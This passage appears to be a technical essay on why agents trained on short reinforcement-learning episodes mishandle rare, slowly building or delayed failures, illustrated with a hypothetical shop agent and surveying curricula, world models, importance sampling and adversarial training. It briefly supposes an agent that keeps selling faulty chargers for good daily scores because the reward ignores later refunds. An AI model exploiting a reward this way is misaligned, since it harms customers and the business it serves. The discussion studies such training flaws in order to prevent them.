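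Here sⱼ is the chance that everything is still correct after j problems, p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σⱼ is the reliability of the extra skills needed at depth j. The figures imply that σ₂ is about 0.51, so difficulty handling the chain reduced the model's accuracy on the second problem far more than errors on single problems did.

Training on single problems therefore helped little, raising accuracy on chains of two only from 35.1% to 39.4%. The researchers instead used a curriculum of increasing difficulty, training the model for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Accuracy rose to 58.5% on chains of two, from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Training only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths, did not improve performance on long chains.

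Each training stage also improved performance on chains longer than any the model had practised. After training on chains of up to four problems, it solved 9.2% of chains of five, almost as many as it solved after training on chains of five. Accuracy improved on harder problems that were not chained, roughly doubling from 5.1% to 10.5% on a 2024 mathematics competition for school students.

Motwani and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed to train directly on full chains grows exponentially with their length, while the curriculum avoids this. Suppose, for example, that the model initially handles each new link 40% of the time. It completes a chain of ten in about one attempt in 9,500, so almost every attempt gets no reward. With a curriculum, the earlier links are already reliable when a new one is added, so about 40% of attempts succeed at each stage.

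The proof assumes that practice on shorter chains doesn't change the extra skill needed at the next depth, but the experiments suggest that it improves that skill slightly. Before training, the success rate on chains of four was 33% of the rate on chains of three. After training on chains of up to three, it was 41%. Direct training may therefore be more likely to work than the proof implies when the skills at different depths overlap.

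Other developers lengthen episodes in a similar way. *KLong* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with time limits that increase in stages. In *Long-MDR* (2026), the trainers give a research agent a small allowance of tool calls and raise it to 75 turns as the agent improves. They found that starting with a large allowance mostly produced long stretches of poor actions after the agent had gone wrong.

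A curriculum solves the problem of rare success. Early in training, an agent almost never earns a reward on a long chain, but it earns rewards on shorter chains often enough to learn from them. The shop agent has the opposite problem, because nearly every day without a backup goes well. Starting with single days and working up to weeks would make it better at running the shop, but server failures would be just as rare per day of practice.

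### Finding the relevant information

The length of a task also affects how much information an agent has available. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to process tables of data in 4, 8 or 16 steps. At each step, a model received the tables produced so far and chose between two possible next operations. The training was supervised, meaning that the trainer gave the correct action at every step, so the models didn't have to discover it by trial and error.

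A small model trained on 4-step tasks completed all 20 test tasks of that length, 5 of 20 tasks with 8 steps, and none of 20 with 16. Nie and colleagues then hid the contents of every table except the ones needed for the next correct operation. Without further training, the same model completed all 20 of the 8-step tasks and 18 of the 20 with 16 steps.

Both versions of the display contained everything the model needed, so missing information can't explain the failures. The shorter display also contained a strong hint about the right operation, because choosing which tables to show requires knowing that operation. Given this hint in words, the model completed 7 of 20 tasks with all the tables visible and 19 of 20 with the unneeded tables hidden. The amount of text alone doesn't seem to be the cause either, since adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step tasks lowered the number of successes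 only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

An agent in a real business may also lack the information it needs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes between the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether the system keeps information between sessions. A shop agent whose memory resets every night can see that it has 60 units of cash, but not that it had 80 a month ago.

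### Room for repair

The objector in the LessWrong discussion, who pointed out that extra time leaves room to correct mistakes, gave examples of tasks that get easier with more time. A chess grandmaster with a minute on the clock may lose to someone they would beat in a slow game. A company head who can't judge job applicants reliably can hire one, see how they do, and replace them if necessary. The objector also suggested that some long tasks are just many short ones in a row. A thousand games of noughts and crosses, with one total score at the end, needn't be much harder to master than a single game.

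An agent that repairs its errors can complete much longer tasks, but its chance of success still falls as tasks get longer. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its actions and any unrepaired error ruins the task, it completes a 100-action task 37% of the time without repair. If it notices and repairs 95% of its errors, it succeeds 95% of the time. Over 10,000 actions, the errors it misses accumulate, and its chance of success falls below 1% even with repair.

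Nie and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model that they had not trained on the tables. It made at least one invalid call in each of 20 attempts at a 16-step task, but it still completed the task in 16 of them because the system rejected invalid calls without damaging the tables and allowed 32 calls per attempt.

An agent that has time to correct its mistakes may not use it well. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that models trained on the shortest examples gave up too early. Models trained on examples four times as long were best at recovering on tasks that required it, but they sometimes broke work they had already finished. They would produce a working program, notice a small formatting problem, and introduce a new error while trying to fix it. On one task, these models succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared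 with 5 of 8 for models trained on examples half as long, though these numbers are small.

The objector's most striking example was OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program that Cotra also cited. It learned to send its whole team to fight a monster called Roshan, which takes time and health but earns an item that brings one player back to life. The objector estimated that the program's training horizon was about a minute and that the benefit came 20 or 30 minutes later. If so, the program had learned to give up time and health for a benefit far beyond its horizon.

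The delay can't be very long, because the game removes the item after five minutes if nobody has used it. With the two-minute horizon Cotra gives, a reward five minutes away still counts for about 8% of its size, and killing the monster also brings some immediate rewards. OpenAI Five also played whole matches in training, so its episodes contained both the fight and its consequences. Its horizon was short only in that later rewards counted for less. The example shows that a modest discount horizon can support useful investments, but not that an agent can learn about consequences that come after its episodes end.

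### Longer tasks with something going wrong

These experiments show that skill learned on short tasks can carry over to longer ones, but none tested whether an agent trained on short tasks could survive rare, damaging events in long ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept everything but length the same, and the maths chains contain no such events.

Nie and colleagues came closest to testing resilience. After an agent had correctly completed four steps of a 16-step task, they made one invalid call on its behalf and let it continue. A model with 8 billion parameters completed all 50 tasks when the tables had the same form as in training. But the model had trained on tasks of the same length, the invalid call did no damage, and 27 calls were left for the remaining 12 steps. A harder test would train agents on short tasks, run them on much longer ones, and then take away something they depend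 on.

Even without such a test, the results suggest when skill is likely to carry over. The agent must see the relevant state and distinguish it from everything else. The long task must consist of parts the agent knows from short ones. The agent must also stay in states it has practised, because Myers and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover new ones. How far these conditions hold depends on the kind of rare failure.

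Skill learned on short tasks carries over best when failures are random shocks. Because the server has the same chance of failing each day, the right decision about backups never changes, and an agent that has learned it can apply it for a year without predicting the failure. But a bad habit carries over just as easily, and tests on slightly longer tasks won't reveal it. A shop without backups is 99.9% as likely to survive two days as one, which looks like perfect generalisation, but only 83% as likely to survive a year as half a year.

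A shock can also push the agent out of the states it has practised. Suppose the agent runs a shop and a supplier stops delivering for a month. If each training episode is a single day that starts with full shelves, the agent may see many times the day deliveries stop, but it never has to run the shop through the four weeks that follow. Short episodes can therefore teach precautions against a random shock but leave out most of the recovery. Starting some episodes in the middle of such a month would let the agent practise it.

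Failures that build up over time meet none of the conditions if every episode starts with a healthy shop. Day 150 of the surplus looks like an ordinary day in many respects, but the agent has never had so much stock and so little cash, and it can't see the trend without records. If short episodes instead start at every stage of the build-up, Myers and colleagues' result suggests that a suitable agent could in principle link them, much as the courier links short trips into a long one.

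When failures are delayed, skill that carries over to longer tasks can do harm. An agent that earns good daily scores by selling bad chargers may keep selling them for months, and the better its skill carries over, the more refunds arrive. After the first three weeks, it also faces a steady flow of complaints about earlier sales, which it never saw in training if every episode began with a clean record. An agent with a general habit of fixing its mistakes might notice the connection and stop selling the chargers, but one that has learned to treat each complaint as a separate problem might keep selling them and become very good at answering complaints.

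Skill learned on short tasks carries over only when the long task consists of familiar parts, so it can fail to carry over when conditions change. WisPaper reports that Kim and colleagues' models could handle longer Sudoku puzzles but struggled with ones that needed a solving technique absent from their training. Nie and colleagues found that even a change in how the task is presented can cause failure. They trained one version of the 8-billion-parameter model with only the relevant tables visible, and it completed 49 of 50 tasks. When all the tables were visible, it completed none, although the operations and correct answers were the same. Another version, trained with all the tables visible, completed all 50 tasks under both conditions. Both versions had practised at full length, so the difference came from how training had presented the task.

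## Learning about rare failures from text and world models

A shop agent built on a language model has been pretrained on text about server failures, bankruptcies and recessions. The main reply to the worry about short training is that an agent doesn't need to experience a crash in training if its pretraining text covered crashes.

### Reading about a crash

The objector in the 2022 discussion gave the example of a trading system trained on centuries of market data, which would have learned from crashes that no living trader saw. The objector compared this to an image classifier that can identify more kinds of terrier than almost anyone because its training data include pictures of them all, although a person may need fewer pictures to learn a new breed. If the same is true of rare failures, remembering many kinds of failure matters more than learning new ones quickly.

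Text also gets round the limit of episode length, because a paragraph can describe how surplus stock ruined the shop over 200 days. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that predicting the next token can teach a model how the world changes, although nobody designed it for that purpose. What the model learns depends on which part of an account it has to predict. For example, a news story might describe an owner who ordered too much for months and then couldn't pay her suppliers. The model practises predicting consequences if the story starts with the orders, and working out causes if it starts with the unpaid suppliers. A manager's diary gives it practice in choosing actions. Writers also tend to pick out the few facts that mattered over the whole period, which would be hard to spot among the details of a day's sales records.

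Even direct experience of short episodes can teach an agent something about longer periods. An agent with fifteen minutes to win a favour from an employee would do better if it understood that he hates his job and plans to leave within three months. But this gives the agent only a weak reason to learn about slow processes, because simpler skills usually help more in fifteen minutes, and it has no reason to learn about slow changes that leave no visible trace in the episode.

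### What the written record leaves out

Text covers only the failures that somebody noticed, understood and wrote down. Most shops that close leave no account of why, and an owner may blame a recession for a closure that surplus stock caused. Text also misrepresents how often failures happen, because newspapers report crashes and ignore quiet days. Rough odds are enough to justify a cheap precaution such as a backup. Accurate odds matter more for a second supplier, which costs the shop about 5% of its income in every normal month.

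The agent also has to recognise that its own situation resembles one it has read about. This is hard because historians choose their details knowing how events ended. On day 150 of the surplus, nothing in the shop's stock list or bank balance shows that a bankruptcy is already under way.

War and competition also keep producing new failures, as the example of the generals in the 2022 discussion suggests. The more a shop agent reads about fraud, the fewer schemes will work on it, but a fraudster who has read the same books will then have a reason to invent a scheme that none of them describes.

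### Knowing what to do and doing it

An agent may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap with multi-armed bandits, games in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average payoffs. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button the score

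average reward so far + C × √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of presses so far, N the number of times the player has pressed this button, and C a constant. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. The player always presses the button with the highest score, starting with any it hasn't tried.

The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps each. Its calculations identified the right button in 87% of cases. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (64% in the paper's introduction).

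The model did much better, coming close to the performance of UCB, when the researchers had every button tried at the start so that it didn't have to choose to explore. It could use information about rewards but tended not to give up a likely reward to get that information. Making a backup similarly means accepting a small, certain loss for an uncertain benefit, although these games contained no rare disasters. Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models and call for research on more capable ones.

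### Looking further ahead than the training episodes

A planner can make fuller use of an agent's knowledge by using a world model to predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. The planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting point, so a model trained on single days can produce a forecast for a year. Extending the forecast only requires changing a setting in the planner.

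Planning with a learned world model can overcome the problem of a reward that stops at closing time. If the training data contain enough server failures, a model that predicts one day at a time learns that a shop without backups has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin each day. A planner that uses this model to look 20 days ahead and averages over possible futures will then make backups, even though no training episode lasted more than a day.

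The method works best when everything that matters is visible and varies within an episode. Suppose the shop has 100 units of cash and loses 0.5 a day to surplus stock. A model trained on days with different order sizes can learn that large orders reduce the cash balance. The planner can then add up the daily losses and predict on the first day that the money will run out on day 200, even if no training episode contains the collapse.

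Small errors also add up, however. If the model puts the loss at 0.45 a day, it predicts that the cash will last until day 222. The error grows faster if each mistake affects later predictions, for instance because an overestimate of cash leads the model to predict larger orders. Let the model add an error of 0.05 units each day while its existing error grows by a fraction g. After T days the total error is

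0.05 × ((1 + g)^T − 1) / g

| Days ahead | Errors only add up (g = 0) | Errors also grow 2% a day (g = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 129 |

In the last case, the error is larger than all the cash the shop started with. The planner can limit this error by checking the real balance every morning and planning again, as the controllers of chemical plants do. Its forecast for the next 30 days is then accurate to about 2 units, so it may have enough warning to cut orders.

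Planning again doesn't help if the model leaves out the cause of the failure. For example, customers may be losing trust in the shop without any sign of it in a day's records. Zhu treats such cases as partial observation, where the agent has to infer the hidden state from its history of observations and actions. An agent whose memory resets every night has very little history to infer it from.

The model may also be wrong about states absent from its training data. If that data includes only shops with money in the bank, the model may correctly predict that a shop's cash will fall to minus 20 units, but wrongly predict that the shop will keep trading as usual.

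An agent can even be good at long tasks without having learned how likely rare events are. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent chooses between goals can recover a world model from those choices. The error in the recovered probabilities is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. The agent can handle goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

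For a server failure with P = 0.001, an agent with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 could be wrong about the probability by up to 0.0047, so it could treat the failure as impossible. The formula rules this out only when n reaches about 2,200. Richens and colleagues also show that the choices of an agent that cares only about immediate results reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that the environment's rules never change, so it doesn't cover permanent ruin or changed conditions.

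### Extreme weather and unused simulators

Weather forecasting is a real test of how learned models handle extremes. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), earlier evaluations found that these models had serious shortcomings in forecasting record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones, which raised the concern that they do well only in conditions common in their training data. Newer models have improved, and one of them, FGN, forecast the paths of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than IFS-ENS, a physics-based system. However, most storms follow familiar physics, so this is weaker evidence about events unlike any in the data.

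A model can also help find dangers that nobody has recorded. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the initial conditions that would make a weather model turn the storm west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and the method produced similar extremes from four other hurricanes. A planner could search a model of the shop in the same way for ordinary events that together cause ruin. The search would find only failures the model can represent, and some of those might result from errors in the model.

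Even an accurate simulator doesn't help an agent that doesn't consult it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process both images and text try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In the interactive tasks, such as moving boxes or crossing a frozen lake, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did worse on average when they had access to it. The GPT-5 models were the exception. The models also misused about 15% of the simulated outcomes.

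One mistake was to simulate a single future and treat it as certain. A simulated month in a shop without backups has only a 3% chance of a server failure, so an agent that made this mistake would usually conclude that backups waste money. The agents were general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, and training might teach them to use a simulator better.

### Simulating state changes during pre-training

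Developers can train a language model to write out the effects of its actions as it plans, instead of relying on a separate simulator. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model trained from scratch on artificial tasks, so the researchers knew exactly what its training data contained.

In each task, the model had to recall recipes from pre-training and combine ingredients in the right order to make a target item. Short tasks took up to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more. The tests used new combinations of familiar items. One version of the model learned to give the next action directly. The other first wrote out the relevant recipes, worked backward to identify the missing ingredients, and then chose an action.

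Writing out these changes raised average success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks and by 45.8 percentage points on long ones. The share of long tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 42.9 percentage points. The version that gave actions directly learned faster at first, but its performance peaked at a lower level.

Knowing the individual steps wasn't enough for longer tasks, though. After pre-training only on short tasks, a model solved 93.12% of short tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 0.83% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding a twentieth of the available middle-length examples raised success on middle-length tasks to 51.88%. A model trained on all the short and middle-length examples solved 2.71% of long tasks. Adding a twentieth of the long examples raised this to 11.46%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.54%.

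This suggests that a few complete accounts of how businesses fail could help a shop agent disproportionately, because they show how familiar steps connect. But recipes always worked and nothing broke at random in the study, so the study provides no direct evidence about resilience to shocks.

When the training data contained twice as many poor planning patterns as good ones, average success on long tasks fell to zero. Ordinary text also contains many accounts of people handling crises badly. A reader may learn from these mistakes, but a model trained to continue the text is also trained to reproduce them.

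### Which failures this knowledge can cover

Text is most useful for common kinds of random shock, because accounts of server failures and bankrupt suppliers are plentiful and usually include the precautions that would have helped. A world model trained on short episodes can also learn about these shocks if its data contain enough of them. A planner can then use the model to compare the cost of a precaution with losses over a year.

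Text and world models complement each other for failures that build up slowly. An agent can use the model to add up a daily loss of cash, and can learn from text that suppliers stop delivering when they aren't paid. It still needs to see the loss in its own records. To anticipate a delayed failure, the agent depends more on text, since a model of single days includes the sale of bad chargers but not the refunds three weeks later, which someone who has read about retailing would expect.

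Changed conditions are the hardest case for both text and world models. Text can help when the change resembles an earlier one, as a new customs law often does. When a change has no precedent, text offers only general advice, such as keeping some cash in reserve. A world model trained on data from before a new law will keep predicting the old prices until it receives new data.

### What short training does to this knowledge

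Reinforcement learning on short tasks can strengthen useful knowledge when using it leads to reward within an episode. In experiments by Men and colleagues, a model that had learned equal numbers of good and poor planning patterns solved 6.04% of long tasks at least once in eight attempts. After GRPO training on short tasks alone, with rewards only for the final result, it solved 18.33%. Good planning had helped the model succeed on short tasks and carried over to longer ones. When poor patterns outnumbered good ones two to one, the same training raised success on long tasks only from zero to 1.88%.

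Men and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is good at selecting general habits but poor at adding detailed knowledge. In another test, they trained a model to imitate a teacher that always succeeded but used different recipes. The share of all tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 44.03% to 36.60%. They also found very few attempts in which the model made a wrong step and still succeeded, and they recommend training on examples that begin after a mistake.

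Evidence from bandit games is mixed. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a small Gemma2 model try about 12% more of the available buttons. Adding a reward for trying new buttons had a larger effect, raising the share tried from 50% to 70%.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two other language models on games of 50 steps. The models performed about as well on average as standard bandit algorithms, even in games six times as long. But they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early, sometimes giving up on a good button after a few poor results. This happened even though the training method added an estimate of reward after the last step. The models that learned to imitate UCB often beat it on average by exploring less. The two studies may not conflict, because they measured different things. An agent can try every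 button once and still abandon the best one too soon.

Suppose the agent in the shop starts out making backups because it has read that servers fail. One-day training, which rewards only the day's takings, would gradually remove this habit. The agent might still explain correctly why shops need backups if asked.

Correcting the reward may not be enough with GRPO. In its original form, the algorithm divides differences in score by the standard deviation of scores in the group. Suppose a group contains 16 attempts at the same day, half of them with backups, and takings are otherwise steady. In about 99% of such groups, no unprotected server fails, so the attempts with backups score 0.01 units lower. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns that difference into a strong push against backups. When a server does fail, the loss of 300 units greatly increases the standard deviation, and dividing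 by it cancels most of the loss's extra weight. The rare group with a failure can't outweigh the hundred or so without one, so the agent learns to skip backups even though the reward is correct.

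## Making rare failures common during training

A trainer who uses a simulator can raise the daily odds that the shop's server fails, rather than wait for a rare failure. If the server fails every ten days, the agent sees plenty of failures, but it also learns to expect far more of them than will occur in use. A statistical technique called importance sampling corrects for this.

### Changing the odds and correcting the score

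Let p be the true chance that an episode contains the failure, and q the chance that the trainer sets in the simulator. Let L be the loss in an episode with a failure and M the loss in one without. The true average loss is pL + (1 − p)M, but the simulated episodes average qL + (1 − q)M. To recover the true figure, the trainer multiplies the score of every episode with a failure by p/q, and the score of every other episode by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The average is then

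q × (p/q) × L + (1 − q) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) × M = pL + (1 − p)M

The chosen chance q cancels out, so the average is right for any q between 0 and 1.

Suppose the server fails once in 10,000 days and a failure costs the shop 300 units of present and future income. A shop without backups loses 0.03 units a day on average, three times the 0.01 units that a backup costs. The trainer raises the failure rate to q, set at one in ten, and counts each failure at a thousandth of its size, or 0.3 units. Failures now happen every ten days on average, so the average daily loss is still 0.03 units. The agent needs about 80 episodes at this rate to learn that backups are worth their cost, compared with about 90,000 at the natural rate.

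This saving depends on how the trainer defines the score. It holds if a normal day scores 0 and a failure scores −300. If the trainer counts the shop's whole expected income, a normal day scores about 301 and a failure scores 0. After weighting, nine days out of ten score about 334 and the tenth scores 0. The average is still right, but the results vary so much that the agent needs about 1,100 times as many episodes as it would without staged failures. Subtracting a normal day's score before applying the weights avoids the problem.

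GRPO needs a higher q because every group of attempts without an unprotected failure still pushes the agent strongly towards skipping backups. Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts in a group skip the backup. If q is one in ten, 43% of such groups contain no unprotected failure, and the agent still learns to skip backups. If q is one in two, fewer than 1% contain none, and the agent learns to make backups.

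Long episodes cause a different problem. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that the weight for a whole episode is a product with one factor for every step. If the trainer raises the daily failure rate to one in ten and runs the shop for a year, a year without failures has a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁷ in the simulator and a weight of about 5 × 10¹⁶. Such a year is the most ordinary outcome and should carry nearly all the weight, but it would practically never appear. With one-day episodes, each weight has a single factor, so short episodes are an advantage here, provided the score includes an estimate of the shop's later income.

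### Getting the true rate wrong

The trainer has to know p to calculate the weights. The table shows what happens if the trainer misjudges p by a factor of ten, when the true rate is one in 10,000 and the shop can buy full protection at one of two prices.

| Rate the trainer assumes | Weight on a failure | Estimated loss per day | Buys protection at 0.01 a day? | Buys protection at 0.1 a day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
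| 1 in 1,000 (too high) | 0.01 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 0.001 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100,000 (too low) | 0.0001 | 0.003 | No | No |

If the trainer assumes too high a failure rate, the agent gives up 0.1 units a day to avoid an average loss of 0.03, which wastes 0.07. If the assumed rate is too low, the agent refuses protection that would mean giving up little, and loses 0.02 a day on average. Too little caution loses less on average, but the loss comes as a 3.6% chance of ruin each year instead of a steady daily amount.

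A trainer who leaves out the weights makes a far larger error. With a failure every ten days and a loss of 300 each time, the agent would give up a whole day's revenue for protection.

Importance sampling therefore still requires data on rare failures, but the data can come from outside the agent's training. For example, a server manufacturer may have records from thousands of machines, and the trainer needs only one number from them.

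### Raising the rate of known events

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) is an early demonstration of these weights in reinforcement learning. It covers events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind that knocks over a robot. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much the rare event contributes to each state's value and raises the event's rate accordingly, so it doesn't need a fixed q.

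Their main test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The network had no spare links, so one broken link cut some cities off and led to large penalties for undelivered traffic. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The algorithm settled on a rate of about one failure per link every 54 days, and its estimate of the network's value soon became steady. An ordinary learning method reached the same estimate much more slowly and with large swings. The slower learning mattered because each episode covered ten simulated years and took a lot of computing. In a smaller test with a one-in-1,000 event, the ordinary method received 2,300 times as much data and was still less accurate.

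The experiments evaluated a fixed policy without improving it. *FIRE* (2022), which deals with moving computing services between servers near their users, applies the same weights in Q-learning, so the agent learns what to do about failures.

Frank and colleagues assume that the event's true rate is known, and expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice. They also assume that the agent's actions don't affect whether the event occurs. That assumption suits random shocks such as the server failure, but not the slow build-up of surplus stock, which the agent's own orders cause and which has no daily rate to raise. Raising the rate can also do harm when the failure is delayed. For example, if the simulator offers the shop faulty chargers ten times as often, but the score still leaves out refunds that arrive after closing time, the agent gets ten times as much practice at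 selling faulty chargers.

### Searching for situations in which the agent fails

Sometimes the trainer doesn't know which situations are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict them. A good agent fails too rarely to provide examples. One of their agents, which kept a simulated human body standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. They therefore trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The network learned to use the starting conditions to predict how likely the agent was to fall. To test the final agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, picked the one with the highest predicted risk and ran the agent from there.

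For the typical standing agent, this search found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after a median of 5 episodes, about 198 times fewer than random testing. The speedup in hours was smaller, 61 times for the standing agent and 27 times for driving, because training the predictor also takes time.

The predictor can also guide importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues tested risky starting conditions more often than they naturally occur, then weighted the results to estimate the true failure rate. For the standing agent, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

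The paper used the search to test finished agents. It also suggests adding the failures found to the training episodes, but doesn't try this. One of its comparisons gives a reason for caution. Restarting the agent from the exact conditions that had caused failures in training was often an efficient way to find new failures, but in one case it found none, even though the agent could still fall from other starting conditions.

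The search also fails if the final agent fails in completely different ways from its weaker predecessors. For example, a weak shop agent may go bankrupt by setting silly prices, while a better one may set sensible prices but slowly overstock until it goes bankrupt. The search can find this slow failure only if the starting conditions include shops with a large surplus of stock and the predictor has learned that such shops are at risk of bankruptcy.

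*SENTINEL* (2026) also uses failed attempts to guide the training of language-model agents. One component looks for recurring mistakes in those attempts, and another writes new tasks that target them. The agent trains on those tasks and tries again, which exposes new weaknesses. Because the method targets errors the agent has already made, it can't reveal a rare failure that none of the attempts contained.

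### Training on the critical moments

Liu and Feng argued in their work on the curse of rarity that most moments on the road carry no information about safety. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed every state that wasn't critical to safety from the training data and joined the remaining ones together, so that the learning method trained on one critical moment after another.

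This study used records of real traffic to train the other cars on the road to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply, that would test the self-driving car. Importance weights then converted the resulting crashes into an estimate of the self-driving car's crash rate in normal traffic. The researchers tested a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. They report that this evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than waiting for crashes in normal traffic.

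That speed-up applies to measuring how safe a car is. The same editing could also help teach a car to drive safely, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

The method depends on recognising critical moments. On the road, a rule based on distance and speed identifies them fairly well. The method would also work for a shop's random shocks, because the day the server fails stands out. In the surplus-stock collapse, however, each of the 200 days adds a little to the problem and none looks critical, so removing the uneventful days would remove the cause of the collapse.

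### Letting an opponent cause the trouble

A trainer can also train a second agent to cause failures instead of choosing them in advance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), one agent learned to control a simulated robot while an opponent learned to push it off balance. The opponent lost whatever reward the controller gained. The two took turns training, so the pushes became harder to withstand as the controller improved. The controllers also coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the ground's friction, which the opponent had never done.

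The trainer has to limit the opponent's power. If the opponent could break the shop's server and cancel every delivery every day, no policy would succeed and the agent would learn nothing. If the opponent could cause only one disruption a month, the agent would learn to prepare for the worst single disruption. There is no p/q correction, because the opponent chooses events for the harm they do, not for how often they happen. The agent's caution therefore depends on the trainer's limit instead of the true rate of these events.

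In short episodes, the opponent is as short-sighted as the agent. It gets no reward for leading the shop to overstock if the collapse comes 200 days after the episode ends, so it focuses on sudden shocks. To make it cause slow or delayed harm, the trainer would also have to score it on the shop's later value.

### Starting just before the trouble

Short training episodes can include failures that take many days to build up if they start part-way through the build-up. The trainer can run the simulated shop for 200 days, save a copy of its state each evening, and then start one-day episodes from any of the 200 copies. No learning has to happen during the 200-day run, and many episodes can start from the same copy.

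Changing the starting state usually needs no p/q correction, because it alters only how often the agent practises in that state. Unlike changing the failure rate, it doesn't alter what happens after an action. If the agent can clearly recognise day 150 of the surplus, the best order on that day is the same however often the agent practises it.

The correction is necessary if the agent can't tell which stage the shop has reached. Suppose half of the training shops are close to collapse and the agent sees only today's sales, which look the same in all of them. It will treat every shop as having an even chance of being close to collapse, and cut orders that a healthy shop needs. To correct for this, the trainer weights each starting state by its natural frequency divided by its chosen frequency.

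*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that use software tools. The researchers collected failed attempts from nine models and had another model mark the turn at which each attempt first went wrong. They then restored the environment to its state just before that turn and let the agent continue with a written hint about how to avoid or repair the error. Finally, they trained the agent to imitate only the continuations that completed the task, with the hints removed.

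These examples mattered more than the other kinds of corrective training data in the study. Removing these examples lowered the agent's score on customer-service tasks with unreliable tools or difficult users from 45.9% to 41.3%, while removing examples that restarted the whole task from the beginning lowered it to 42.4%. On a harder set of tasks, removing mid-attempt starts lowered the score from 12.3% to 8.9%.

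The first mistake is easier to find in such tasks than in a failing shop, where surplus stock begins with an order that is only slightly too large, and an analyst looking back from the bankruptcy may blame the last unpaid bill. Starting training episodes at every stage removes the need to identify the mistake, but it requires a simulator that continues correctly from each saved state.

Saved states also go out of date. Once the agent stops overstocking, copies of overfull shops no longer show where its habits lead, and it may have started to run down its stock of spare parts instead. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) similarly criticizes fixed collections of errors because they stop matching the mistakes an agent currently makes. Its method simulates errors during training. The shop agent's trainer could likewise generate new long runs from time to time and replace the old copies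 with states from them.

### Optimising for the worst outcomes

A trainer can change which episodes count toward the training objective without making failures more frequent. A common choice is to optimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst share α of episodes. If α is 5%, the training method keeps the 50 worst episodes from a batch of 1,000 and adjusts the policy to improve those.

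Training on only the worst 5% of days discards 95% of the data, and the remaining 5% may not include the failure that matters. If a server fails once in 10,000 days, about 90% of 1,000-day batches contain no server failure, and their 50 worst days are days with poor sales. A failure that appears counts 20 times as much as it would in an ordinary average. In the shop, the average loss over the worst 5% of days is 0.6 units, so an agent trained on enough data would give up as much as 0.6 units a day to avoid an average loss of 0.03.

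Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a further problem that they call blindness to success. The training method learns only from the worst episodes, so when an agent occasionally tries a better strategy and does well, the method discards those episodes and never reinforces the strategy. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training gets stuck with a poor policy.

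The method first trains the agent on all episodes, good and bad, then gradually narrows to the worst ones. Meanwhile, it samples harsh conditions more often than they naturally occur, so that the agent still has to deal with them. This worked better than earlier methods in a maze, a driving task and a server allocation problem, including cases where standard training for the worst outcomes failed completely.

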